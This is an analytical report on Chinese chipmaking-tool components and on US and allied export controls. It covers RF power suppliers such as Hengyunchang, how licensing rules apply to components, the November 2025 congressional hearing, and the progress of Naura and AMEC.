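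Two American companies, MKS and Advanced Energy, dominate the market for radio-frequency power supplies. Their main foreign rivals are Trumpf Hüttinger of Germany and Daihen of Japan. Hengyunchang's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its annual report, cites Frost & Sullivan estimates that foreign companies, chiefly these four, had nearly 88 percent of the Chinese market for power supplies used in chipmaking in 2024. GMT8 Press, a news site, reports that the same consultancy put that whole market at 6.56 billion yuan, or about $900 million.

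The foreign companies spend far more on research. Between 2022 and 2024, Advanced Energy spent $605 million and MKS spent $800 million, though both also develop many other products. Hengyunchang spent 114 million yuan, or about $16 million.

Hengyunchang's prospectus lists three areas in which Chinese power supplies in general lagged in mid-2025. Most still relied on analogue control, which responds more slowly to changes in the plasma than Advanced Energy's digital systems. Few Chinese firms offered high-power supplies or ones that cover a wide range of frequencies. No Chinese firm had a product like the tailored bias supplies used for etching below 10 nanometres. These shape the wave to offset the charge building up on the wafer, so the ions hit it with similar energies instead of the range of energies that an ordinary supply's smooth wave produces. This helps the etch remove one material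 while sparing the next.

### Hengyunchang

Hengyunchang, founded in 2013, began developing power supplies for chipmaking tools in 2018 with Piotech, China's leading maker of plasma deposition tools. After more than two years of trials, it began delivering them in volume in the second half of 2020. Qualifying such a part involves testing it on a bench, in a tool and then on real wafers. Toolmakers and fabs rarely change suppliers afterwards, because fabs want every copy of a tool to behave identically.

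Piotech has remained Hengyunchang's largest customer, providing 63 percent of its revenue in 2024, compared with 8 percent from AMEC and 5 percent from Naura, the two main Chinese makers of etchers. Piotech also owns about 3 percent of the company. Heavy reliance on a few customers is normal in this business. Applied Materials and Lam Research together provided 69 percent of Advanced Energy's revenue from chip equipment in 2024.

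Frost & Sullivan estimates that Chinese suppliers provided more than half of Piotech's radio-frequency power systems in 2023, when their share of the national market was below 7 percent. A determined toolmaker can evidently switch to domestic suppliers much faster than the rest of the industry. Hengyunchang says its work with AMEC, Naura and others sped up after the American controls of October 2022 made secure supply essential to their survival.

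Hengyunchang's products have also improved. The company says its second generation, Bestda, supports the 28-nanometre node, and that its third, Aspen, is in mass production for 7 to 14 nanometres. The prospectus, from less than a year earlier, listed Aspen only for 14 nanometres. A fourth generation, Cedar, combines the generator and matching network in one unit and offers control of complex waveforms. The company intends it for 5 nanometres and below, but customers were still testing it in April 2026.

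By its own comparison, Hengyunchang is about one generation behind Advanced Energy. It matches Aspen's specifications with those of Advanced Energy's fourth generation, but Advanced Energy launched a fifth in 2023. The specifications also need some caution, because Hengyunchang gives Bestda's frequency-tuning time as under 10 milliseconds in its prospectus but under 100 milliseconds in its later annual summary. AMEC certified that Aspen performs comparably to American products and meets the needs of one of AMEC's etchers. This is better evidence than a certificate from Piotech, which owns shares in Hengyunchang and so gains from its success.

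Fabs have a more urgent need for these supplies as spare parts for the imported tools they already own. After the United States put China's main fabs on the Entity List, they could no longer get spare parts or repairs from their foreign equipment suppliers, according to Hengyunchang. In 2021 the company delivered a generator to SMIC to replace an imported one in an etcher, and a year later its generators and matches replaced foreign ones in SMIC's deposition tools. Its revenue from technical services, which include such replacements, was only 2.9 million yuan in 2024, or half a percent of the total. But a replacement generator can keep a whole imported tool running, so its value to a fab may be much greater than its price.

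Hengyunchang's revenue rose from 158 million yuan in 2022 to 541 million in 2024, then fell 2 percent in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue fell 12 percent from a year earlier and net profit fell 50 percent, according to 恒运昌 (2026), the company's quarterly report. The company attributes the 2025 decline to the timing of its customers' orders, trials and deliveries.

Competition from other Chinese suppliers may be another reason. Naura bought the radio-frequency business of a former state broadcasting equipment factory in 2020, and now has a subsidiary that makes generators, matches and flow controllers. Injet Electric, a Sichuan maker of industrial power supplies, began mass-producing radio-frequency supplies in late 2023, and AMEC invested in the subsidiary responsible for them a few months later. Naura and AMEC, two of Hengyunchang's most important potential customers, therefore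 have a stake in its rivals. A fall in Hengyunchang's sales does not mean that Chinese toolmakers have returned to imports.

Money is unlikely to be the main constraint for now. In January 2026, Hengyunchang raised about 1.56 billion yuan before costs, almost three times its annual revenue, by selling nearly 17 million new shares at 92.18 yuan each, a price published in the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026). It planned to spend most of the money on factories and research. The Shenzhen government has also drawn up a plan to allot it industrial land, because its rented premises of less than 11,000 square metres were too small.

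### The foreign parts inside Chinese parts

A Chinese generator can still depend on foreign chips. Hengyunchang lists trade restrictions among its business risks because it buys some electronic components from overseas. Since 2021 it has introduced Chinese versions of vacuum and ceramic capacitors, microcontrollers, power transistors, and some of the converters and programmable chips that measure and control the output. As of mid-2025, it had chosen Chinese candidates for all its components but was still testing them.

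Spending is a poor measure of this dependence. Capacitors accounted for 34 percent of Hengyunchang's material costs in 2024, power transistors for 11.5 percent, and chips and chip modules for only 9 percent, but a generator cannot work without those chips. One converter on the purchase list takes 65 million readings a second, nearly five for every cycle of a 13.56-megahertz wave. A slower or noisier converter would give the generator less accurate measurements of the plasma to respond to.

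Chips should be easier to stockpile than chucks, since they are small and do not wear out in the same way. Replacing a chip in a design is harder than stockpiling it, because toolmakers expect a component to stay the same once they have approved it. Hengyunchang may therefore have to repeat customer trials after changing an important chip. Its suppliers may also use foreign inputs and face the same problem. Domestic share counts only the firm that sells the finished component, so it tends to overstate how well China could cope without imports.

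Hengyunchang also resells imported parts, which brought in 82 million yuan in 2024. That was 15 percent of its revenue, down from 33 percent in 2022. The pumps come from Japanese and German brands, and the flow controllers come from two Japanese brands. The company has begun developing its own flow controllers, so it is following something like the integrator's route, selling customers a proven foreign part first and trying to replace it later.

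### Vacuum pumps and valves

A small flow of gas expands to a much larger volume in a vacuum. If a tool feeds in 100 cubic centimetres of gas a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure, and holds its chamber at 1.3 pascals, the pumps have to remove about 130 litres every second.

Etchers usually pump out gas in two stages. A turbomolecular pump, whose blades turn tens of thousands of times a minute, knocks gas molecules towards its outlet. It cannot compress the gas to atmospheric pressure, so a dry pump behind it does the rest. The dry pump has no oil in the gas path, because oil vapour could drift back and contaminate wafers. Both pumps need narrow gaps between moving parts and must run for long periods while corrosive gas and powdery waste pass through them.

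Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan are among the leading makers of dry pumps. Edwards, Shimadzu of Japan and Pfeiffer of Germany make turbomolecular pumps. Hengyunchang says that Chinese suppliers have a moderate share of gas, liquid and vacuum systems overall, but that most high-end versions are still foreign. It considers turbomolecular pumps especially difficult, and says that Chinese products in this group are less consistent and stable than foreign ones.

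In the same system, isolation valves close off a line or a pump, and transfer valves open to let a wafer through and then reseal the chamber. A control valve in front of the pump regulates how much gas the pump draws. In the example above, if that valve let the pump draw 5 percent too much gas, the chamber pressure would fall by about 5 percent and the etch would change.

Wear is the main difficulty with transfer valves. If a chamber handles 20 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, its valve must open at least 160,000 times a year, and a seal that leaks or sheds particles after 80,000 openings would be useless. The Swiss company VAT is the leading supplier. Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China’s semiconductor supply chain*, a 2024 market analysis, found that Chinese suppliers were starting to win sales of isolation valves on price, but that transfer valves for the most advanced processes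 were still hard to find in China.

### Mass flow controllers

A mass flow controller measures how much gas passes through a line and adjusts a small valve to keep the flow at its setting. Errors matter most at low flows. A controller with a range of 100 cubic centimetres a minute and an error of up to 1 percent of that range can be off by as much as 1 cubic centimetre a minute at any setting, which is 1 percent of a flow of 100 but 20 percent of a flow of 5. A gas that makes up a small part of the mixture can still determine the shape of an etched trench, so chipmakers want controllers that are accurate at the actual setting, respond quickly and withstand corrosive gases.

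Horiba and Fujikin of Japan are leading suppliers of gas flow controllers, and MKS and Brooks Instrument of the United States also make them. Chinese firms have entered the international market by buying foreign companies, but Hengyunchang says Chinese toolmakers use only small numbers of controllers developed in China. Besides a technical reason, it gives the commercial reason that a controller is a small part of a tool's cost, so a toolmaker saves little by switching to a cheaper one and risks spoiling wafers. A threat to foreign supply would give toolmakers a stronger reason to switch than a lower price would.

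### Chokepoints and ordinary goods

Yole Group forecast that Chinese companies would supply 13.5 percent of the subsystems used by Chinese toolmakers and fabs in 2024, a share worth $391 million. Less than six years earlier, the share was only a few percent. This average covers parts at very different stages of replacement by Chinese products. The table below uses Frost & Sullivan's estimates for power supplies and Hengyunchang's descriptions for the other parts, for which reliable percentages are scarce. Hengyunchang was seeking investors, so it had an interest in portraying a large market still open to Chinese suppliers.

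| Part | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share of China's market | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency generators and matches | Four, two of them dominant | Under 7% in 2023 and under 12% in 2024, by value | Fast matching and tailored waveforms for advanced etching |
| Vacuum pumps | At least four | Moderate for vacuum and gas systems as a group, mid-2025 | Reliability over long use, especially in turbomolecular pumps |
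| Vacuum valves | One leader and several smaller firms | Moderate for the same group, mid-2025 | Transfer valves that stay tight and clean |
| Mass flow controllers | At least four | Low, mid-2025 | Accuracy, and little saving from a switch |
| Gas lines and cabinets | Many | Moderate for vacuum and gas systems as a group, mid-2025 | Purity and corrosion resistance in high-end versions |

Gas lines and cabinets are closest to becoming ordinary goods. Fortune Precision (富创精密), a Shenyang company that makes them and metal parts for tools, sells to Tokyo Electron, Naura and AMEC. Its revenue grew 17 percent in 2025, but it made its first annual loss since listing, according to its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Its average price for gas delivery systems fell 23 percent. The average for mechanical and electromechanical parts fell 60 percent, though a shift towards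 smaller and cheaper parts could explain much of the drop.

Power supplies are harder to classify. Yole Group found Chinese suppliers of generators and matching networks competing strongly on price in 2024, yet Hengyunchang's gross margin rose that year to 49 percent, more than twice Fortune Precision's in 2025. Supplies for deposition and less advanced etching are probably becoming ordinary goods. The fast, tailored supplies for the most advanced etchers are still chokepoint components, as are the best transfer valves and probably the best flow controllers.

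Two American companies dominate radio-frequency power supplies, so American export controls alone can do more damage there than in pumps, valves and flow controllers, where the strongest suppliers are mostly Japanese and European. China could still buy power supplies from its own Hengyunchang or, if Germany and Japan allow the sales, from Trumpf Hüttinger and Daihen.

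## The American cut-off of components to Chinese toolmakers, and what allies still sell

American suppliers need a licence to sell any component to most large Chinese toolmakers, and BIS presumes it will refuse. Suppliers in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands can sell the same toolmakers most kinds of component without an American licence. A Chinese toolmaker that loses its American power supplies can therefore look for replacements in allied countries as well as at home, which gives Chinese component makers more time to improve.

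### From restricted uses to named companies

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of certain tools for making advanced chips. It also restricted sales of other goods if the buyer would use them to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. Export lawyers call this an end-use rule, because whether a sale needs a licence depends on how the buyer plans to use the goods. A power supply that needs no licence when sold to a Chinese glass factory may need one if the buyer will put it in an etcher. The rule can apply even if the supplier isn't certain of the purpose, since ignoring obvious warning signs counts as knowledge.

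The end-use rule applied even to Chinese toolmakers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet named. It also covered American toolmakers that buy parts made in China, because they send American goods and designs to their Chinese subcontractors. In October 2023, BIS revised its equipment controls and gave American and allied toolmakers a temporary licence while they looked for other suppliers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It also limited the end-use rule to goods on the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of goods by technical description. This limit excluded the most ordinary parts.

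Many companies had warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that foreign firms would "design out" American products by redesigning their own goods to avoid anything under US rules. BIS replied that its licensing policies now took account of how easily a buyer could replace the item. This makes particular sense for components, because if a Japanese pump would do the same job, refusing a licence for an American one loses the American company a sale and hardly delays the buyer.

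The controls on advanced tools also cover components "specially designed" for them, whoever the Chinese buyer is. Under US regulations, a component generally meets this definition if it is for use in a restricted tool, but there are exceptions, such as when a component with the same function, performance and fit already goes into an unrestricted machine. An electrostatic chuck with heater zones laid out for one advanced etcher would probably need a licence, while a standard pump that also goes into display-coating machines probably would not. The integrator's route relies heavily on standard parts, so this control does not block most of it.

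BIS went further by putting the toolmakers themselves on the Entity List, which restricts American components of every kind, down to screws and cables. It listed SMEE, China's main maker of lithography machines, in December 2022. On 2 December 2024 it added 140 companies, including Naura, Piotech and the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. According to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, the additions covered nearly every major Chinese supplier of chipmaking tools, components and materials.

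AMEC, one of China's two main etcher makers, was the notable exception. It had recently asked BIS to remove it from a list of approved buyers, who can receive certain goods without individual licences but must accept American inspections. Rhodium Group took the request as a hint that AMEC was confident it could manage without those goods. Nearly a year later, McGuire was still urging BIS to blacklist every Chinese toolmaker and all their affiliates.

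The December 2024 package also contained two foreign direct product rules, which apply to goods made outside the United States. One covers advanced tools going to any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of tools, components and accessories, but only if they go to one of sixteen organisations that BIS marked with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. The sixteen are mostly fabs and research centres with ties to Huawei or SMIC. BIS listed Naura and the other toolmakers without the footnote, so their listing restricts American components but not most foreign ones.

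### When a power supply needs a licence

Suppose that one of the radio-frequency generators described in the previous section costs $20,000 and is on the Commerce Control List, but is ordinary enough that its technical characteristics alone would not require a licence for China. The table shows how these rules combine when different suppliers sell it, or a version of it, to different Chinese buyers.

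| Generator | Buyer and purpose | American licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, specially designed for a restricted etcher | Any Chinese buyer | Yes | Country-wide control |
| American, standard | Naura, for a new etcher | Yes, with a presumption of refusal | Entity List |
| American, standard | Unlisted toolmaker, for a new etcher | Yes | End-use rule |
| American, standard | Unlisted fab making older chips, as a spare part | Usually not | No restricted buyer or use |
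| Japanese, with $6,000 of controlled American content | Naura, for a new etcher | Yes | Content above the 25% de minimis threshold |
| Japanese, with $3,000 of controlled American content | Naura, for a new etcher | No | Content below the threshold, and no footnote 5 |
| South Korean, containing one chip made with American equipment | Fab with footnote 5 | Yes, if the generator is within the rule's range of goods | Foreign direct product rule |
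| Japanese, containing the same chip | Fab with footnote 5 | No | Japan is exempt |

The Japanese company in the fifth row could avoid American jurisdiction by replacing only $1,000 of its $6,000 in American electronics, because the threshold is 25 percent of $20,000, or $5,000. Only American content that would itself need a licence for China counts towards the total, so most ordinary electronics add nothing to it. A Japanese generator could therefore contain many American parts and still be exported to Naura without an American licence.

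The two rows for unlisted buyers differ only in how the buyer uses the generator. A fab can use it to repair an imported tool, but a toolmaker cannot build it into a new tool. A supplier may find it hard to tell how the generator will be used, especially if it sells through a distributor.

Naura could buy the generator with $3,000 of American content even if Japan lost its exemption. The foreign direct product rule that covers a wide range of components applies only to buyers whose listing carries the footnote, and Naura's does not. To stop the sale, Washington would have to both end the exemption and add the footnote to Naura's listing. McGuire recommended both. Ending the exemption alone would mainly restrict Japanese and Dutch sales to advanced fabs, and sales of the most advanced tools anywhere in China.

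### The affiliates rule and the Hua Hong letters

The Entity List applies to the organisations BIS names, so a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule on 29 September 2025. According to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), an article by the American law firm Skadden, the rule extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties.

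The affiliates rule also added up the stakes of different listed owners. If Naura owned 30 percent of a component maker and another listed toolmaker owned 25 percent, the combined 55 percent would have put the company under the restrictions. Such shared ownership is plausible because Chinese toolmakers invest in their suppliers. An American chip supplier would have needed a licence to sell to a majority-owned Naura subsidiary even if BIS had never named it, but Piotech's small stake in Hengyunchang would not have been enough to restrict that company.

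BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. In exchange, China suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS has not said whether it will change the rule before bringing it back. For now, the table's "Naura" rows do not cover a Chinese toolmaker's unlisted subsidiaries, though the end-use rule can still apply to them.

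The truce did not stop BIS from restricting sales to individual fabs. In April 2026 it sent letters ordering at least a handful of equipment companies to halt shipments of certain tools and other materials to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were thought to be among the recipients, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. American officials believed the two sites might make China's most sophisticated chips. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips at one of them, and sources believed the other was still under construction.

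Such a letter takes effect without the usual rule-making but applies only to the companies that receive it. In the same report, McGuire called the letters overdue but argued they would work only if they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. One source said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant still under construction. The letters restrict what a fab can buy but not what Chinese toolmakers can buy. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with Chinese ones, whose makers can still get components from allied countries.

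The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, restricts sales of advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. It tightens controls on the use and manufacture of AI chips but does not mainly concern components for chipmaking tools. So as of December 2026, the most important American measures on components are still the end-use rule, the control on specially designed parts and the listings of December 2024.

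### What allied suppliers can still sell

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export licensing list in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted several types of lithography and deposition tools that September. According to McGuire, these country-wide lists are aligned with the American one, and all three still allow exports of certain DUV lithography machines to China. The allied lists also cover components specially designed for the listed tools. But McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the allies had no other restrictions on exporting components to China, and none aimed at Chinese toolmakers.

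McGuire wants stricter controls, so his account deserves some checking. *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball 2025), testimony by a former White House adviser, supports it and adds that American and allied companies may sell China even some components of EUV machines. Ball also wants tighter controls, but evidence had already come in 2023 from a commenter on the American rules who seems to have had the opposite concern, that the United States was acting alone. The commenter pointed out that no ally had told its citizens to seek licences for otherwise unrestricted goods that support advanced chipmaking in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not dispute this in its reply.

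Hengyunchang's resale of Japanese and German parts in 2024 also fits McGuire's account. These sales show that Chinese customers already had an established channel for buying allied components before the December listings, but not how suppliers reacted to the listings, because the year was almost over by then. Total sales to Chinese toolmakers are harder to determine, because customs statistics record the type of goods and the country they come from but generally not whether the buyer was a toolmaker or a fab.

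The gap helps a toolmaker more if its tools can take components from several vendors, as many can. A Chinese firm whose etcher accepts either an American or a Japanese generator can change suppliers after a fairly short round of tests. A firm that designed its etcher around one American model may have to change the matching network, the control software and the process settings, and then persuade fabs to accept the revised machine. A listing would hurt the second firm more, though its engineers could probably still adapt the etcher to a Japanese generator faster than they could develop their own.

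The United States also bars Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and McGuire says that all American companies stopped. Allied companies still kept engineers at such sites, including those of SMIC and Huawei. These engineers can install spare parts and diagnose which part has failed, a diagnosis the fab might not manage alone. McGuire considers their help especially important for lithography and thinks China probably could not keep its ASML machines running without it.

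The 33 countries exempt from the foreign direct product rules include Germany, where Trumpf Hüttinger makes generators and Pfeiffer makes pumps. Washington expected exempt countries that make chipmaking equipment to adopt equivalent controls, and Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands would probably do so quietly. Germany had resisted such controls until then. BIS could have removed any exempt country from the list, but a year later McGuire still described the lack of allied controls on components as a significant loophole.

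South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel do not have the exemption, so their suppliers need American licences for some sales that Japanese suppliers can make freely. For example, if a footnote 5 fab wanted a replacement chuck, BIS might claim jurisdiction over one from the South Korean maker MiCo but would exempt a Japanese one.

Even if the United States ended the exemption, it might not be able to restrict every allied component. McGuire describes the foreign direct product rules as applying to items that contain American content or a chip made with American equipment. Every modern generator and flow controller probably contains one or the other, but a ceramic chuck is mainly ceramic and metal and may contain neither.

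Rhodium Group read the rules more broadly, saying they also apply when the factory that made the product, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, contains even one American chip. On that reading, a Japanese chuck would come under American jurisdiction if the furnace that fired it had an American chip in its controls, provided the rule covers chucks. The Japanese government could avoid this uncertainty by restricting chucks under its own law. Japan's cooperation matters more to Washington for chucks than for power supplies, because Japan dominates the chuck market and American jurisdiction over chucks is less certain.

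### The hearing of November 2025

On 20 November 2025, a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their components. The witnesses were McGuire, Ball and Kevin Wolf, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department. They agreed that American controls work better when allies join in, but differed on how hard to push the allies and how much damage American companies should accept in the meantime.

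McGuire wanted Washington to use its jurisdiction as leverage by suspending the exemptions for all 33 countries and restoring each country's exemption once its controls fully matched the American ones. He also wanted Washington to put every Chinese toolmaker under footnote 5, which would cut off allied components directly. He argued that this would put American component makers on an equal footing with foreign competitors, since neither could sell to the toolmakers.

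His main evidence was that the foreign direct product rules of December 2024 had worked for tools. American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the following three months. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies had fallen slightly by March and April 2025, compared with the whole of 2024. The second finding is weak support for the rules because Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from them, and a few months of data can easily reflect the timing of large orders.

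Ball preferred to begin with diplomacy, but considered it essential to use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy did not succeed in the near term. He was especially concerned that American firms could not sell some tools to Chinese customers while Tokyo Electron could sell them equivalent ones. This left the United States with the "worst of both worlds", because its companies lost revenue and China still got the technology.

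Wolf had made a similar argument for years, but drew a more cautious conclusion. Wolf (2021), in *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, written for a congressional commission on China, argued that controls imposed by the United States alone are usually counterproductive in the end. If an ally's company can supply the same product, the Chinese buyer turns to that company and China loses nothing. The company spends some of the extra income on research and develops a better product, while its American competitor has less money to keep up, and after a few years the American industry is weaker.

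This argument holds only if the foreign company has a good enough substitute and can make more of it. Both are likely for pumps and flow controllers but less likely for the most advanced generators, though American controls would give Trumpf Hüttinger and Daihen a strong incentive to catch up.

The best figures on lost sales are for tools, and they are hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 percent, so these customers' share of that total more than doubled. McGuire cites this as evidence that allied firms replaced American ones. But ASML has no American rival in lithography, and Chinese fabs were stockpiling its machines, so its sales would probably have grown anyway. Tokyo Electron's sales alone would be a better test,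 because it competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials.

In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) praised the strict controls that the United States and its partners had imposed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. He argued that the coalition of 38 countries was far more effective than American rules on foreign goods would have been alone, because its members also restricted goods made without any American technology. Similar allied controls could cover simple components such as ceramic plates and valve bodies, which American rules may not reach.

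McGuire argued for pressuring allies in the way Washington built the coalition against Russia. It applied its rules to foreign goods and exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls, and he wrote that the same approach could work for chipmaking tools. But most of those allies saw Russia's invasion as a direct threat and had relatively little high-technology trade to lose. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers got about 40 percent of their revenue from China in 2024, so their governments have more reason to resist. Threatening to end the exemption might still work, but the Russian case does not show that it would.

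At the hearing, Wolf asked Congress to be precise about what it meant by a loophole. He said an item should need a licence if national security requires it and not otherwise, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary of the session. This test is useful for components. The end-use rule reflects a judgement that China's toolmaking is itself a security concern. If so, it is odd to restrict an American pump but not an equivalent Japanese one. There is little reason to restrict either pump if it makes no difference to what China can build.

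Wolf also stressed that BIS needs people who can apply the rules. Medill on the Hill, a news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that he encouraged Congress to find more subject experts, Mandarin speakers and staff with intelligence experience for the agency. Component controls would need more of this expertise than tool controls, because a few large companies sell most of the tools, while many smaller ones sell pumps, valves, ceramics and electronics. McGuire also asked for more money for enforcement.

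Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, raised a different objection. She said the Trump administration had turned export controls into a bargaining tool, and that Beijing might now see any new restriction as a return to the trade war. Ten days earlier, for example, BIS had suspended the affiliates rule in a deal over rare earths. Allies have less reason to accept losses for their own companies if Washington might trade away its own controls.

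### How the cut-off affected Chinese toolmakers

Rhodium Group found that Chinese toolmakers had spent years before the listings of December 2024 stockpiling components and reducing their dependence on American suppliers, and predicted that losing those suppliers would not slow them much. The combined sales of China's five largest publicly traded toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 percent in each of the previous nine quarters, roughly the period since the end-use rule took effect. That rule evidently did not stop them from growing, though it may have slowed them.

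Revenue at Hengyunchang, a Chinese power supply maker, fell slightly in 2025. Toolmakers would have been likely to turn to it if the listings had caused a sudden shortage of generators, so the fall suggests that they still had stocks, bought from allied suppliers or switched to other Chinese firms. The timing of customers' orders may also explain it.

Stocks run out sooner when a company is growing. Suppose a toolmaker used 400 American generators in its first year after being listed and increases production by 30 percent a year. It would need 520 in the second year, so a stock of 800 would last about 21 months, or until around September 2026 for a toolmaker listed in December 2024. The company could stretch its stock by saving American generators for its most demanding machines and using Japanese or Chinese ones in the rest, so any shortages may only now be starting to appear.

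The setbacks from switching suppliers can also stay hidden for a long time. A toolmaker may deliver the same number of machines, but its engineers may spend months testing replacement parts instead of developing the next model. A fab may accept a machine for older chips but reject it for more advanced ones. Neither problem would affect revenue at first. Publicly traded companies also have reasons not to disclose shortages, which could worry customers, or foreign suppliers, which could attract the attention of BIS. So it is unclear how much the listings have delayed any particular Chinese tool.

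Suppliers outside the United States may also be more cautious than the law requires. Rhodium Group thought that some would hesitate to sell to listed toolmakers, because BIS could later add to their listings the footnote that extends its jurisdiction to foreign goods. A Japanese pump maker that also sells to American companies might decide that one Chinese customer is not worth the risk, but another might speed up deliveries while they are still legal. What suppliers may legally sell is therefore only a rough guide to how many components Chinese toolmakers receive.

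### Subsidiaries, front companies and resellers

The best-documented ways around the controls involve complete tools. Before December 2024, overseas subsidiaries of American toolmakers could sell certain foreign-made equipment to some Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not supply. Rhodium Group describes concerns that American suppliers had set up such subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia under non-American managers, who were not subject to the restrictions on US persons. The foreign direct product rules of 2024 were partly a response to this. The rules exempt neither country, so the subsidiaries now need licences for the tools they cover.

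Chinese companies can also buy through firms that BIS has not listed. McGuire says that GTX Semiconductor was set up to get round restrictions on a Shanghai chip research centre, and that the memory maker YMTC has a network of subsidiaries that helps it obtain restricted equipment. Some of these purchases may have been legal, since an unlisted affiliate is not automatically restricted while the affiliates rule is suspended. Such a sale is illegal if the seller knows the goods will go on to a listed company and has no licence.

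Components are probably easier to divert than tools. When a commenter warned in 2023 that Chinese fabs might resell American equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already needed its permission and that exporters typically had staff on site to help run the machines. A fab would struggle to move and restart something as large as an etcher without the maker noticing. But a generator or flow controller fits in a crate, and its maker may never visit the fab that ends up using it.

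Many components also pass through distributors. An American maker might sell 50 flow controllers to a dealer in Southeast Asia, which sells them to a trading company in Shanghai, which delivers them to a listed toolmaker. The maker could ask for the final customer's name, but would have to rely on the dealer's documents. Second-hand tools are another possible source, since a buyer can strip an old etcher for its pumps and generators. American rules still apply to the American parts, but BIS probably can't track every used machine.

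There is much less public evidence on the scale of component diversion than on that of tools. Smuggling is less attractive while allied suppliers can legally sell similar parts with a warranty and technical support. If Japan and Germany stopped those sales, more buyers would turn to resellers and pay higher prices for parts of less certain quality. That uncertainty would be a serious problem for a toolmaker that has to deliver identical machines. A few hundred generators from mixed sources could keep old machines running, but they would be a poor basis for a new product line.

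## Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier: the pace in etching, deposition and cleaning

The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers took over a quarter of chipmaking-tool sales in China in 2026, up from under a tenth in 2021, according to an article from *The Economist* carried by the Hindustan Times. Naura, the largest of them, had six and a half times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2020. Chinese firms have got furthest with machines that clean wafers and strip used photoresist. They are gaining in etching and deposition, but have hardly begun to replace foreign lithography machines.

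### What Naura and AMEC sell

Naura sells machines for etching, deposition, heat treatment, wet cleaning, photoresist coating, bonding and ion implantation, in which a beam of charged atoms changes how well parts of the silicon conduct. Its annual report for 2025 also lists furnaces for other industries and electronic components such as resistors and capacitors, so its revenue is somewhat higher than its sales of chipmaking tools. According to Industrial Securities (2025), a Chinese broker, Naura sold more than 6.5 billion yuan of deposition tools, 5 billion of etchers, 1 billion of heat-treatment tools and 500 million of wet-cleaning tools in the first half of 2025. These four categories made up at least 80 percent of its revenue.

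The state owns a large part of Naura. The state-owned Beijing Electronics Holding and a subsidiary held 40 percent of the shares in June 2026, according to Naura's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). The Big Fund, the national investment fund for chips, held about another 5 percent. Beijing Electronics also controls companies that bought 1.18 billion yuan of equipment and parts from Naura in 2025, or 3 percent of Naura's sales. Naura expects to sell them up to 3.75 billion yuan of goods in 2026, though their 2025 purchases were less than half of what it had forecast.

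AMEC is more specialized. Etchers brought in 9.83 billion of its 12.38 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Two kinds of deposition tool brought in only about 500 million yuan, but their sales had more than tripled in a year. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said in May 2025 that its products covered 30 percent of all categories of chipmaking equipment, according to the Chinese news site ECNS. AMEC wants to work with partners to offer 60 percent of the high-end categories within five to ten years. It may get there partly through acquisitions. In December 2025 it announced a plan to buy control of a Hangzhou company that makes machines for polishing wafers flat.

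ECNS also reported that the Japanese research firm Global Net ranked Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, and AMEC thirteenth. Naura's rank is doubtful because Global Net used some estimates. Brokers at the time forecast Naura's 2025 revenue at 46.8 to 52 billion yuan, but the company later reported 39.4 billion. The ranking would also put Naura ahead of KLA, one of the five companies that dominate the industry.

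### Which nodes the tools work at

AMEC's etchers cover every node from 65 to 3 nanometres, and fabs had more than 8,800 of its process chambers in production by June 2026, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. A fab etches each wafer many times, and some of those steps are much easier than others, so an etcher can cover the 3-nanometre node by doing only one of the easier steps.

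The newspaper also reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has bought AMEC etchers in volume for its 5- and 3-nanometre lines. TSMC can buy from anyone, so this is good evidence that the machines are competitive in some steps, but it does not show that a fab could use them for all its etching at these nodes.

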